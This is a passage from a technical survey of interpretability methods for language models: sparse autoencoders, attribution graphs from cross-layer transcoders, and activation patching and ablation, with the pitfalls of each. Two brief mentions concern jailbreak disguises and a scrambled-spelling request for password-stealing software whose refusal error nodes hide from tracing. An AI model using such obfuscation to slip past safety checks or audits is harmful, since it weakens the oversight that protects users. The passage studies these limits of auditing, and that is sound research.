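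Even a feature that appears every time may not mean what its label suggests. In feature splitting, a larger SAE replaces one general feature with several specific ones, so the list of concepts depends on the SAE's size. Absorption is harder to notice. If an SAE has a feature for words that start with L and another for the word "lion", the general feature may fail to activate on "lion" because the specific one already encodes the first letter.

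The sparsity penalty rewards this. Let a and b be directions of length 1 at right angles, with a standing for "starts with L" and b for everything else about "lion", and suppose the activation on "lion" is a + b. With two separate features, each at strength 1, the penalty is

λ × (1 + 1) = 2λ.

A single feature that points along (a + b)/√2 rebuilds the activation just as well at strength √2, with a penalty of only about 1.41λ. Training therefore favours a "lion" feature that includes the information about the letter. *A is for Absorption* studied this effect by comparing SAE features on a first-letter task with the directions found by linear probes, which use only a weighted sum of the activations. The label "starts with L" would be correct for nearly every passage that activates the L feature, and a test with 50 random non-activating passages would probably contain no lions. But someone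 who used that feature to detect words beginning with L would miss some of them for no visible reason.

### SAEs against simpler methods

Even without knowing a model's true features, we can test whether SAEs help people do something. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) chose a task that seemed to suit SAEs. They collected 113 datasets of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a headline came from a front page, and trained classifiers on a model's activations. Some classifiers used the raw activations and others used a small set of SAE features. For each dataset, they picked the method that did best on validation data, first from the ordinary methods alone and then with SAE classifiers included. This simulates having to choose a method without seeing the test results.

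With plenty of balanced data, the SAE classifier was selected on 14 of the 113 datasets, and adding it as an option slightly lowered average test performance. It gave no average gain when examples were scarce or one answer was rare. In direct comparisons, it also lost to logistic regression when some labels were wrong and when the test data differed from the training data. Kantamneni and Engels had been optimistic about SAE probing in an earlier post, but they later added a note that their results had become "substantially more negative", partly because better baselines matched the SAEs on the case studies that had first excited them.

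Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar conclusion about one practical problem, detecting when a user intends harm, in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025). The team trained classifiers on harmful and harmless requests, some disguised with known tricks for getting past a model's refusals, and tested them on new requests and new tricks. A linear probe ranked harmful requests above harmless ones about 99.9% of the time on the new data. Classifiers with a single SAE feature did worse. Those with five or more nearly closed the gap but transferred less well to new tricks, though the team had expected them to transfer better. The SAE also lost some of the information, since a probe on its reconstruction instead of the original activation ranked requests correctly about 4 to 5 percentage points less often. After this and other negative results, the team gave SAE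 research a lower priority.

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, disputed what the experiment had tested. Marks argued that even an SAE that broke every activation perfectly into human concepts might not produce a better classifier, because nothing guarantees that a rule built on a few concepts generalises better than one built on everything. The DeepMind team partly agreed and wrote that they had become less sure whether even an ideal SAE should do better. The objection is a good one. A linear probe also starts with labelled examples of what it is meant to detect, while much of the appeal of SAEs is that they might reveal things nobody thought to label. But the objection applies only to this test, and the team's reasons for changing course included failures on several other tasks.

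Marks considers it fairer to let people read the features and discard those that look irrelevant. Kantamneni and colleagues tried a small version of this with OpenAI's o1 model as the judge. For a classifier meant to detect the phrase "living room", o1 ranked a feature for mentions of living rooms first and one for scientific equipment last. Using only the top feature instead of all eight improved the ranking measure by 0.024 on altered test data.

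Marks's own example is a classifier that guesses people's professions from short biographies and relies partly on gender. Marks and co-workers removed that reliance by switching off features that looked gendered, without using examples labelled by gender. Deleting gendered words from the biographies was later found to work well too. Marks accepts that this makes the success less impressive but expects harder cases, where deleting a list of words would not work.

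SAEs did help the DeepMind team find faults in its data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless requests seemed to respond to question marks, and the team realised that only the harmless set contained questions. They cleaned up the data before comparing the methods, so the linear probe also benefited from the discovery. Kantamneni and colleagues could find similar faults by looking at the texts that most strongly activated an ordinary probe. Looking for faults in data still seems a sensible use for an SAE, since a person can check each suspicion against the data and a misleading feature wastes only a little time.

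Results for SAEs have also improved in steering, where researchers raise a feature's strength to push a model's writing towards a concept. In 2025, simple baselines did better than SAEs on a benchmark called AxBench. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the features' automatic labels with ones derived from Stack Exchange posts that users had tagged with terms such as "baseball". They kept features whose activation closely matched a tag and which seemed likely to affect the output, and they tuned the strength of each feature separately. The SAEs then came close to LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights, though asking for the concept in the prompt still worked better. This suggests that SAEs can steer better than the earlier comparison indicated, but the improvement depended on labelled data, which SAEs were supposed to make unnecessary.

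*Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) reports a positive result with the kind of control that Korznikov and colleagues recommend. It matches symbols by their SAE features, giving rare features extra weight, and its tests include two libraries of formal mathematics, Metamath and HOL Light. On those libraries, every simpler transformation of the activations scored more than 0.1 below the SAE on a ranking score from 0 to 1. A random encoder with the same width and similar average sparsity did not reproduce the result, so the result depended partly on the learned features. However, the sparsity match was imperfect. The random encoder had about 123 active features per token on average, against 128 for the trained one, but its median was only 50, and 11% of its features never activated on the calibration sample.

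## Do attribution graphs describe the model or its replacement?

A sparse autoencoder lists what an activation contains at one layer, but not how the network uses it to compute the next layer. Explaining why a model gave an answer requires those steps too, and an attribution graph shows them for a single prompt. The best-known method for producing these graphs comes from Anthropic. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) developed it on a small 18-layer language model and also applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's commercial models.

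### How the method works

Each layer of a transformer has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each token's activation separately and adds the result to it. The MLP's neurons are hard to interpret individually, so researchers replace the whole MLP with a component that is easier to interpret.

The substitute is a transcoder, a sparse network that learns to predict the MLP's output from its input. It is built like an SAE, but an SAE only has to copy an activation, while a transcoder has to do the MLP's work. Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads the activation at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. The predicted output of the MLP at layer ℓ is

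ŷ_ℓ = Σ_{k ≤ ℓ} W_{k→ℓ} a_k,

where a_k lists the strengths of the features that read at layer k, and W_{k→ℓ} holds the directions they write at layer ℓ. Training minimises the prediction error over all layers, plus a penalty for active features. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, of which about 88 were active at each token.

Replacing all the MLPs with the transcoder gives a replacement model whose errors build up from layer to layer. To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model. They fix the attention patterns (how much each token draws on each earlier one) and the factors that rescale activations between layers at the values they had in the original model on that prompt. They also add to each predicted MLP output whatever the transcoder missed. The local replacement model then gives exactly the same output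 as the original on that prompt.

With those parts fixed, the influence of one feature on another is simple arithmetic. If feature s has strength a_s, its edge to a later feature t is

A_{s→t} = a_s × w_{s→t},

where w_{s→t} adds up all the routes from s to t that don't pass through another feature. The edges into t add up to its total input, and t becomes active if that total passes a threshold. Edges can also start from the tokens of the prompt, or from error nodes, which stand for what the transcoder missed.

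One of the paper's prompts is "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the small model completes with "DAG". The graph has three main paths. Features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each feed features for writing that word's first letter in the right position, and these feed a feature for writing "DAG". Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feature for writing "DA" has three inputs: a "say D" feature with strength 4 and weight 0.5, a "say A" feature with strength 3 and weight 0.4, and an error node that contributes 0.8. Its total input is

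(4 × 0.5) + (3 × 0.4) + 0.8 = 4.0,

so half of it comes from "say D", 30% from "say A", and 20% from something nobody can read.

A full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. A pruning program ranks the nodes by their influence on the output along all paths and keeps those that account for about 80% of that influence, usually about a tenth of them. For another acronym, 55 nodes remained. Researchers then group similar features by hand and draw a much smaller diagram of boxes and arrows.

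### A surrogate with more to match

The graph describes the local replacement model. That model's output exactly matches the original's, but this doesn't show that the two work in the same way, because the correction terms force the match whatever the features are, just as the residual makes Steerling's sum correct. Rudin's objection to surrogates therefore applies here, and Ameisen and colleagues raise it themselves. They write that even a transcoder that reproduced every activation in its training data might have learned a different function and might fail on unfamiliar inputs. They call agreement in mechanism "mechanistic faithfulness" and say they cannot guarantee it, only test for it afterwards.

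Like an SAE, a transcoder has much more to match than the surrogates of COMPAS did, since it has to predict the MLP output at every layer. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, compares this to sorting a list. Many algorithms can sort a list, but two that hold the same list in memory after every step are probably the same algorithm. This is an advantage over the older surrogates, but a cross-layer transcoder loses some of it because a feature that reads at layer 1 can supply part of the output of layer 10 without anything happening in between.

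### How close is the replacement?

The rate at which a replacement model agrees with the original means little without a description of the test prompts. When Ameisen and colleagues ran a replacement model without corrections, its most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of prompts. They had chosen prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, to exclude tokens that are trivial to predict. Agreement can be much higher on other prompts. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for the replacement of a model with 0.6 billion parameters.

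Two other figures measure how much of a graph people could read in principle. The completeness score is the average share of a node's input that does not come from error nodes, weighted toward the nodes that matter most to the output. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt without passing through an error node. Ameisen and colleagues give scores of 0.80 and 0.61 for an example graph of the small model completing a sentence from a patent document with "telephone".

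The replacement score is lower because gaps accumulate along a path. If features supply 80% of the input at each step, a two-step path keeps 0.8² = 0.64 of the influence and a four-step path keeps 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41. On the same prompt, separate transcoders for each layer had almost the same completeness, 0.78, but a replacement score of only 0.37. Their paths also tend to be longer, averaging 3.7 steps against 2.3 on another example. Short paths are easier to read, but leaving out real steps would also raise a transcoder's replacement score.

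In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report average scores of 0.902 and 0.617 over 100 prompts for Qwen3-8B, an open model. Their transcoder decides for each token how many features to use at each layer, within a fixed total. It still leaves 27% of the variation in the MLP outputs unexplained. In the same comparison, the transcoder with the worst reconstruction had the second-best replacement score, apparently because it used more features. A high score therefore shows that influence flows through features, but those features may not correspond to the steps in the original model.

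Testing that requires changes to the original model. Ameisen and colleagues removed features one at a time on 20 prompts and measured how much other features changed. The graph's estimates of influence had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects, where 1 would mean the same order. This is the best general evidence that the graphs contain information about the original, but the test is fairly lenient. Each removal covered only a few layers, and attention stayed frozen. As the paper points out, the first link in a chain is also almost certain to pass because the experiment injects the same direction used to compute the edge weight, so only the effects further along can show that the graph is wrong.

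Those effects were harder to predict. When the researchers made the same change in both models and compared the results one layer later, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, and the squared error was about 0.4 of the squared size of the true response. The two numbers fit together, since a prediction with a cosine of 0.8 must miss at least

1 − 0.8² = 0.36

of the squared size, however well someone scales it. Over further layers the directions drifted apart gradually, while the sizes could become badly wrong. Larger transcoders did slightly worse on this test, although they reconstructed activations better. A graph is therefore more trustworthy about neighbouring steps than about a long chain from the prompt to the answer.

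Tests of particular graphs often went better. In Claude 3.5 Haiku's graph for 36 + 59, one path carries the last digit of the sum and others carry its approximate size. When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit was what 9 + 9 would give. By the same reasoning, reversing the features for the final 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. These results support the separation into paths more than they support any exact account of how the paths combine.

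### What the graph leaves out

Freezing attention makes the graph's arithmetic exact, but the graph then can't explain why the model attended to particular tokens. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku when the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The graph attributes the answer "B" to a feature active on the tokens that follow "(B)". It doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct, which is what most needs explaining. A separate search found three features that seemed to mark a correct option, and interventions showed that they affected the answer. Ameisen and colleagues say that in many other cases this limitation made the graphs "essentially useless". In the acronym example, too, "National" has hardly any influence in the graph, possibly because it mainly affects attention.

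Error nodes can also hide the cause of a model's behavior. One prompt asked for password-stealing software in scrambled spelling and capitals, and Haiku refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so nobody could trace the refusal to its trigger. A transcoder trained on ordinary text is likely to do worst on strange prompts like this one, which are likely the prompts an auditor cares about most.

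An attribution graph shows only active features, but inactive ones sometimes matter. Haiku has features that promote saying it can't answer, and features for familiar names switch them off. Explaining why the model answers a question confidently requires knowing that these features would otherwise have been active. Researchers found these features by comparing a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about an invented "Michael Batkin". If they hadn't suspected that something was being switched off, they would have had to search tens of millions of inactive features.

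The final diagram also depends on human judgement. In the acronym example, three features respond to "digital" in different spellings and contexts, and the researchers merged them because only the initial D matters for the acronym. Such groups are common, though merging this one seems harmless. In one set of twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", no single feature was active on all twelve. The researchers tried to automate the grouping but found no method that was good enough.

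The labels given to features can also be wrong. For addition, the researchers could plot how a feature responded to every pair of numbers from 0 to 99, and this exposed mistakes in labels they had based on ordinary text. They had labeled one feature as representing sums ending in 5, but it responded specifically to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. A "harmful request" feature can't be tested on every possible input, so a similar mistake there could go unnoticed.

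### One memorised example

Olah's toy model shows how a transcoder can fit its data and still compute the answer differently. The layer to imitate takes a list of numbers and returns their absolute values. It does this with two neurons for each number:

|x_i| = ReLU(x_i) + ReLU(−x_i),

where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Most numbers in each training example are zero. With ordinary data, the transcoder learned these same neurons. Olah then made one example, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), appear repeatedly, in about 5% of the data. The transcoder now learned a feature that responded to p as a whole and wrote out p as its answer. The original layer has no such feature.

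The sparsity penalty explains why. Handling p correctly takes three active features, one for each 1, while memorising it takes only one. Consider just the first three numbers and inputs that are zero or positive. Suppose, with invented weights, that the memorising feature has strength

ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2),

and that the feature for the first number has become ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − x₃), with similar changes for the other two. On p, the memorising feature has strength 1 and the others are off, so the output is correctly (1, 1, 1). On (1, 0, 0), only the first number's feature is active, and the output is again correct. But on (1, 1, 0) every feature is off, and the transcoder returns (0, 0, 0) instead of (1, 1, 0). If such inputs are rare in training, the average error barely reveals the problem.

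The difference is visible on p itself to anyone who checks how the outputs respond to small changes. In the original layer, increasing x₂ affects only the second output. In the transcoder, it increases all three. The table of these rates of change is called the Jacobian, and for the first three numbers the two tables are

original: (1 0 0 / 0 1 0 / 0 0 1), transcoder: (1 1 1 / 1 1 1 / 1 1 1).

Olah added a penalty for the difference between the two Jacobians, and the memorising feature disappeared, although the features for individual numbers remained slightly distorted. The note presents all this as preliminary, and also argues that a good transcoder of a real model should not match the Jacobian perfectly, because neurons that serve several concepts at once add connections that don't matter.

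### Steps that disappear

The second toy model concerns a failure specific to cross-layer transcoders. In *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, which appeared in 2026, Georg Lange and co-workers built a two-layer network by hand, so they knew exactly how it worked. It takes four inputs, each +1 or −1, and decides whether a differs from b and c also differs from d. The first layer computes

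e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1),
g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1),

and the second computes i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1). If a = 1, b = −1, c = 1 and d = −1, then e and g are 1, f and h are 0, and i is 1. If d changes to +1, g falls to 0 and so does i. The second layer depends on what the first has worked out.

The cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers perfectly with eight features, all of which read the original inputs rather than the results of the first layer. Together they formed a lookup table, with one feature for each of the four input combinations that give a positive answer and four more to cancel the rest. A graph drawn from this transcoder would show the inputs producing the answer directly, even though cutting the connection between the layers breaks the original network. Transcoders trained separately for each layer recovered the two real steps.

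The penalty that Ameisen and colleagues used encourages this. For each feature, the penalty is tanh(c × ‖W‖ × a), where a is the feature's strength, ‖W‖ is the combined length of the vectors it writes to all layers, and c is a constant. Suppose c × a = 1 and each layer needs a vector of length 1. A feature that writes to one layer has a penalty of tanh(1) ≈ 0.76. If it also writes to a second layer, the combined length is √2, and the penalty rises only to tanh(√2) ≈ 0.89. Using a separate feature for the second step would bring the total to 1.52. The penalty therefore pushes training toward a shortcut when it fits the data about as well as the real sequence of steps.

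A table for 16 possible inputs is easy to learn, but a language model's prompts are too varied for a complete one. Lange and co-workers therefore looked for signs of the same tendency in real models. In a cross-layer transcoder for GPT-2 small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while per-layer transcoders trained in a comparable way had features spread evenly across layers. In graphs for Gemma-2-2B, nearly all of the cross-layer transcoder's contributions to the output came from the first two layers, while all layers contributed comparable amounts with per-layer transcoders.

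They also compared the per-layer and cross-layer graphs on the text of the MIT software licence, where Gemma continues "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" with "sell". The per-layer graph included features for lists of present-tense verbs. These features were active on 11 of 20 newly written prompts containing such lists and on none of 20 controls, and suppressing them changed "sell" to "selling". The features had a similar effect on an invented licence. The cross-layer graph had no counterpart to them and made the continuation look like pure recall from the preceding words. The two graphs would have led a researcher to opposite conclusions about whether the model was reciting or using grammar.

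This is good evidence that at least one of the graphs is misleading, but it doesn't establish which. According to the study, the model may really use a lookup here, in which case the intermediate steps are artifacts of the per-layer transcoders. The verb features' effects on other text make that less likely. Later measurements by Zhuo and colleagues also suggest that the collapse into early layers isn't universal. Their transcoder used 13.8 features at the third layer, more than that layer's difficulty would warrant, and only 0.9 at the last, which fits the theory. But it used 12 to 14 features in most layers from 10 to 22, so many of its active features were still in the middle of the network.

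Per-layer transcoders are not a safe standard either. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) compared the Jacobian of a transcoder with that of the MLP it replaced in Gemma 3 4B and found a cosine similarity of about 0.3. Nearly all of that similarity came from features that closely copied individual MLP neurons, and the remaining features reached about 0.05 on their own. A preliminary result from two cross-layer transcoders was that features that wrote more to later layers tended to resemble neurons less. Olah's point about superposition means that a similarity of 1.0 would be the wrong target, but 0.3 is low for a transcoder that is supposed to compute its output the way the MLP does.

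### Replies and repairs

Anthropic's researchers defend the graphs as a source of hypotheses, which interventions then have to test. Other groups have found them useful for this. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *The Circuits Research Landscape*, describe replications by several organisations. For "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", a graph of Gemma-2-2B showed features for Texas leading to features for saying "Austin", as well as a shortcut from Dallas straight to Austin. So a graph can recover an intermediate step. (This one came from a tool that at first supported only per-layer transcoders.)

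*Sparse Transformer* (2026) also provides evidence for transcoders, from tests on a model built so that its true features were known. The directions that transcoders wrote had an average cosine similarity of 0.709 with the true ones, against 0.465 for SAEs. Learning what a layer does, and not only what its output looks like, evidently helps to find the right features, but it doesn't guarantee that a graph will connect them correctly.

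The replications confirmed some of the weaknesses too. For addition, transcoder features act like entries in a table, such as one for a 6 plus a 9. Other researchers have evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them by something like rotation. Lindsey and colleagues write that transcoders can "shatter" such a structure into many separate features. A graph for 57 + 39 may therefore be accurate for that sum without showing the general procedure the model uses to add.

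Work on attention has gone furthest towards filling a gap. A head's decision to attend from one token to another depends on a score that combines the activations at both, so researchers can split it into contributions from pairs of features:

score = Σ_i Σ_j a_i × b_j × M_ij,

where a_i and b_j are feature strengths at the two tokens and M_ij depends on the head's weights. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, add explanations of this kind to attribution graphs. In the multiple-choice example, they could show whether a "correct answer" feature drew the model's attention to option B. The cost is complexity, since 100 active features at each token give 10,000 pairs for a single head. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* reduces the interactions to a few readable components, and Neuronpedia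 (2026), a public site for interpretability tools, now offers a version of circuit tracing that includes attention.

Training transcoders to be more faithful has proved harder. Lindsey and colleagues trained one set further so that the replacement model's predictions would match the original's. The KL divergence between the two models' predictions fell from 0.33 to 0.20, while the reconstruction error hardly changed. But the replacement score dropped slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705, and they didn't pursue the idea. The drop was as much a reason to doubt the score as the training, since the replacement had improved in at least one respect by predicting the original better. Neither the KL divergence nor the replacement score measures whether the replacement's mechanism became more like the original's.

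Lange and co-workers suggest penalizing a feature separately for each layer it writes to, or limiting it to a few nearby layers. They had not tested either, and in an informal trial on Qwen 3 models, separate penalties made little difference to how features were spread across layers. Shabalin and Piotrowski instead initialized a transcoder's features to the directions of the MLP's neurons. After training, 92% of the features still read from a direction similar to some neuron's, compared with 11% after random initialization, with little loss in reconstruction accuracy. Because the features started there, the resemblance is weak evidence that the transcoder computes the way the MLP does.

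Researchers can avoid the replacement model by using the original model's neurons as the units of the graph. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons give as sparse a description as SAE features, and they built a method for tracing circuits through them. The nodes in these graphs are parts of the original model, so they can't be artifacts of a transcoder. But neurons can be harder to interpret than transcoder features. Shabalin and Piotrowski found the two about equally easy to interpret when strongly active, but neurons were harder over their whole range of activation. Transcoders were also much better at isolating specific two-word phrases. The selected feature's strongest example contained the phrase in 75.6% of cases, against almost none for neurons. With either kind of unit, the connections in the graph still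 need testing.

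## Does intervening on a model show that an explanation is right?

Interpretability researchers often answer the critique by pointing out that they can test their explanations. They change something inside the model and check whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. Most of these experiments use ablation or activation patching. Ablation removes what a part of the network contributes, for instance by setting its activation to zero. Activation patching replaces a part's activation with the one it had on a different prompt.

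### What patching and ablation establish

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates patching with a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". A researcher runs the Eiffel Tower prompt, saves the activation of one part of the model, and then runs the Colosseum prompt with that part's activation replaced by the saved one. If the model now completes the Colosseum prompt with "Paris", that part probably matters for recalling where a landmark is.

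In a made-up example, the score for "Paris" minus the score for "Rome" is 4 on the Eiffel Tower prompt and −4 on the Colosseum prompt. If patching the part raises the difference on the Colosseum prompt from −4 to 2, it closes 6 of the 8 points between the prompts, or 75%. Setting the same part to zero on the Eiffel Tower prompt, called zero ablation, might lower the difference from 4 to 1. Patching changes only what differs between the two prompts, while zero ablation also removes whatever the part contributes to both, such as the information that a place name should come next.

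Saliency maps and surrogates can't show that a particular part of the original network makes a difference, because a saliency map scores the inputs and a surrogate imitates the outputs. Interventions are especially good at refuting explanations. In the earlier example, a surrogate used group membership to imitate a score based on prior arrests. Changing a person's group while keeping the arrests fixed would have left the score unchanged, which would have shown that the surrogate's explanation was wrong.

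A successful intervention supports only the claim that changing a particular part of the model in a particular way changed the output by a certain amount on the prompts tested. Researchers usually want to claim more, for example that this part is where the model stores a particular fact.

### Redundant pathways

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a small example of how ablation can mislead. A network receives an input X of 0 or 1. Parts A and B each copy X, and the output is 1 if either copy is 1. When X is 1, setting either part to zero changes nothing, because the other still supplies a 1. Someone who ablated the parts one at a time would conclude that neither mattered. Someone who removed everything except A would find the output still correct and might conclude that A was the whole mechanism. This is overdetermination, in which several causes are each enough to produce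 the effect.

Language models have similar redundancy. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues described a "hydra effect" in which ablating a part that seemed important sometimes left the behaviour unchanged because other parts compensated. Some of these backups are inactive until the ablation, so nobody would find them by looking at which parts are active on an ordinary run. An ablation that leaves the behaviour unchanged is therefore weak evidence that a part doesn't matter. Ablating parts in pairs would solve the problem in the two-copy network, but a network with 1,000 parts has 499,500 pairs, and some behaviours may have three or more backups.

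### Dormant pathways

Researchers often patch a single direction within an activation instead of a whole part, because they expect concepts to correspond to directions. If v is a direction of length 1, and p_A and p_B are the distances that the activations on prompts A and B extend along it, patching from A into B gives

patched activation = activation on B + (p_A − p_B) × v.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds such a direction by training: it adjusts v until the patch changes the output in the desired way.

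Makelov and colleagues showed with a three-unit network that this can succeed for the wrong reason. For an input x, the hidden units are (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. The output therefore equals x. The first unit is disconnected from the output, the second is dormant because it is always zero, and the third carries the signal. Suppose someone runs the network on 1 and patches in values from a run on 5. Patching the third unit gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as it should. Patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2, a mixture of the disconnected and dormant units, adds (2, 2, 0). The hidden units become (3, 2, 1), and the output is

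2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

The patch has the right effect, but it works through a unit that does nothing when the network runs normally.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. The model had to complete sentences in which Mary and John go to a shop and John gives something to someone, where the right answer is "Mary". Earlier work had traced this behaviour to attention heads and found no significant role for the MLPs. Makelov and colleagues nevertheless used DAS to find a direction in one MLP that seemed to carry the order of the names. Patching that direction removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the right name, while patching the entire MLP increased the preference by 8%. At least three quarters of the dimensions in that MLP's hidden activation have no effect on its output. When they removed the part of the direction that lay in those dimensions,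 its effect fell to 13.5%. A direction in the model's main stream of activations passed the same test, with its effect falling only from 140.7% to 127.5%. An effect above 100% means that the model on average preferred the wrong name.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) defended DAS, which several of them had developed. They objected that the test also rejects the good direction in the three-unit network, which is the third unit's direction, (0, 0, 1). Removing the part that the output ignores leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with that remainder gives 1.8 instead of 5.

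However, this calculation leaves the remainder shorter than length 1. Makelov and colleagues patch along the remainder's whole line, which amounts to rescaling it to length 1. The patch then adds (0, 1.6, 0.8), and the output is 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5, so the good direction passes. In a network this small, the bad direction leaves a remainder along the same line and passes too, so the toy example can't show whether the test works. GPT-2's MLP writes to hundreds of dimensions, so different directions can leave remainders along different lines.

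Wu and colleagues' other objections are stronger. Patching the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which Wu and colleagues read as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues reply that several parts may contribute to one signal, so a part can matter even if patching it alone doesn't change the answer. In a separate experiment on factual recall, they trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so the direction may have learned only to return one particular answer.

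A later paper, *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026), explains much of the disagreement. It proves that if you split an activation into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching each part add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of patching the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the other parts push the output in the opposite direction. In the three-unit network, the bad direction contributes +4, the direction (1, −1, 0)/√2 contributes −4, and the third unit contributes +4, for a total of +4. Training that rewards ever larger effects tends to select a part and leave out the parts that counteract it.

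On film reviews, a direction trained in this way moved a small Qwen model's answer three times as far as replacing the entire input did. When Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the training objective, so that the direction was trained to match the effect of the full replacement, most of the excess disappeared across fourteen models. An excess doesn't prove that a direction is spurious, since GPT-2's better direction also had a larger effect than patching the whole activation (140.7% against 123.6%). But a larger effect isn't better evidence, and researchers should also report the effect of patching the whole activation.

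### Circuit scores depend on the ablation

A circuit is a set of parts and connections that supposedly performs a task. To test one, researchers usually ablate everything outside it and measure how much of the behaviour remains. The proposed GPT-2 circuit for the Mary and John task kept 87% of the model's preference for the right name. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) repeated the test with other reasonable procedures, such as ablating connections instead of whole parts, replacing activations with those from another prompt instead of an average, and ablating every token position instead of selected ones. Some versions scored above 100% and others below 0%. The version closest to the original hypothesis had a median well above 100%, so the circuit exaggerated the behaviour it was supposed to reproduce.

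A circuit's score even depends on whether researchers average across prompts before or after computing the percentage. Suppose that the full model's preference for the right name is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 on the first and 2 on the second. Averaging first gives 2.5 for both the model and the circuit, so the circuit scores 100%. Computing a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Miller and colleagues also found wide variation between prompts, so a circuit that looks right on average may be wrong on many individual prompts.

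Some of this variation arises because researchers are asking different questions. Miller and colleagues studied tiny transformers compiled from known programs rather than trained. In one, a connection carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Setting the connection to zero destroys that information and breaks the program, but replacing its activation with one from another input changes nothing. Whether the connection belongs to the circuit depends on whether working out the positions counts as part of the task. When they searched for the circuit with the same ablation that defined the correct one, all three automatic search methods they tested recovered it perfectly.

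A circuit score is therefore meaningful only with a description of the ablation, and the choice of ablation can affect more than the score. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that circuits found under different defensible choices are not functionally interchangeable, so we can't treat them as different descriptions of the same mechanism.

### Many explanations of one network

Fixing the procedure doesn't guarantee a single answer either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) used networks small enough to check exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran every possible sub-network by itself and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read each neuron as a logic gate consistent with its activations. The 85 sub-networks had 45,543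 such readings in total, an average of 535.8 each.

They also worked in the other direction, from an algorithm to the network. There are several ways to compute XOR, such as "a or b, but not both" and "a without b, or b without a". For two candidate algorithms, they searched for groups of neurons that could hold the intermediate values. To score each match, they replaced an intermediate value in both the network and the algorithm with its value on another input, then measured how often the two gave the same output (interchange intervention accuracy). They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

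When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

XOR has only four basic inputs, so an explanation of a network that computes it has very little to account for, and nobody can count a language model's valid explanations in the same way. Networks trained on several gates at once had fewer valid explanations, at least up to four gates. That gives some reason to hope that a model trained on many tasks also has fewer, but Méloux and colleagues are right that somebody would have to demonstrate it.

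The problem becomes extreme if researchers allow any translation between a network and an algorithm. In causal abstraction, an algorithm explains a network if some map translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables so that interventions on both have matching effects. DAS uses linear maps that rotate the activation. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that with arbitrary reversible maps, any algorithm for a task explains any network that performs it. The proof assumes, among other things, that no layer loses information about the input and that every layer can still lead to every output. Under those conditions, a flexible enough map can do the computation that researchers attribute to the network, by working out the algorithm's intermediate value from the input, changing it, and translating the result into an activation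 that produces the required answer.

Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps, to test an algorithm for the names task that first identifies the order of the names and then chooses one. On Pythia language models with random weights, which can't do the task, non-linear maps reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on held-out sentences. On a small random network for a different task, they exceeded 80%. On the largest model the team tested, with 410 million parameters, linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only after full training. Allowing only linear maps therefore makes the test informative, but only if the model encodes the relevant information linearly, which the test can't establish.

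### Four ways for an explanation to fail

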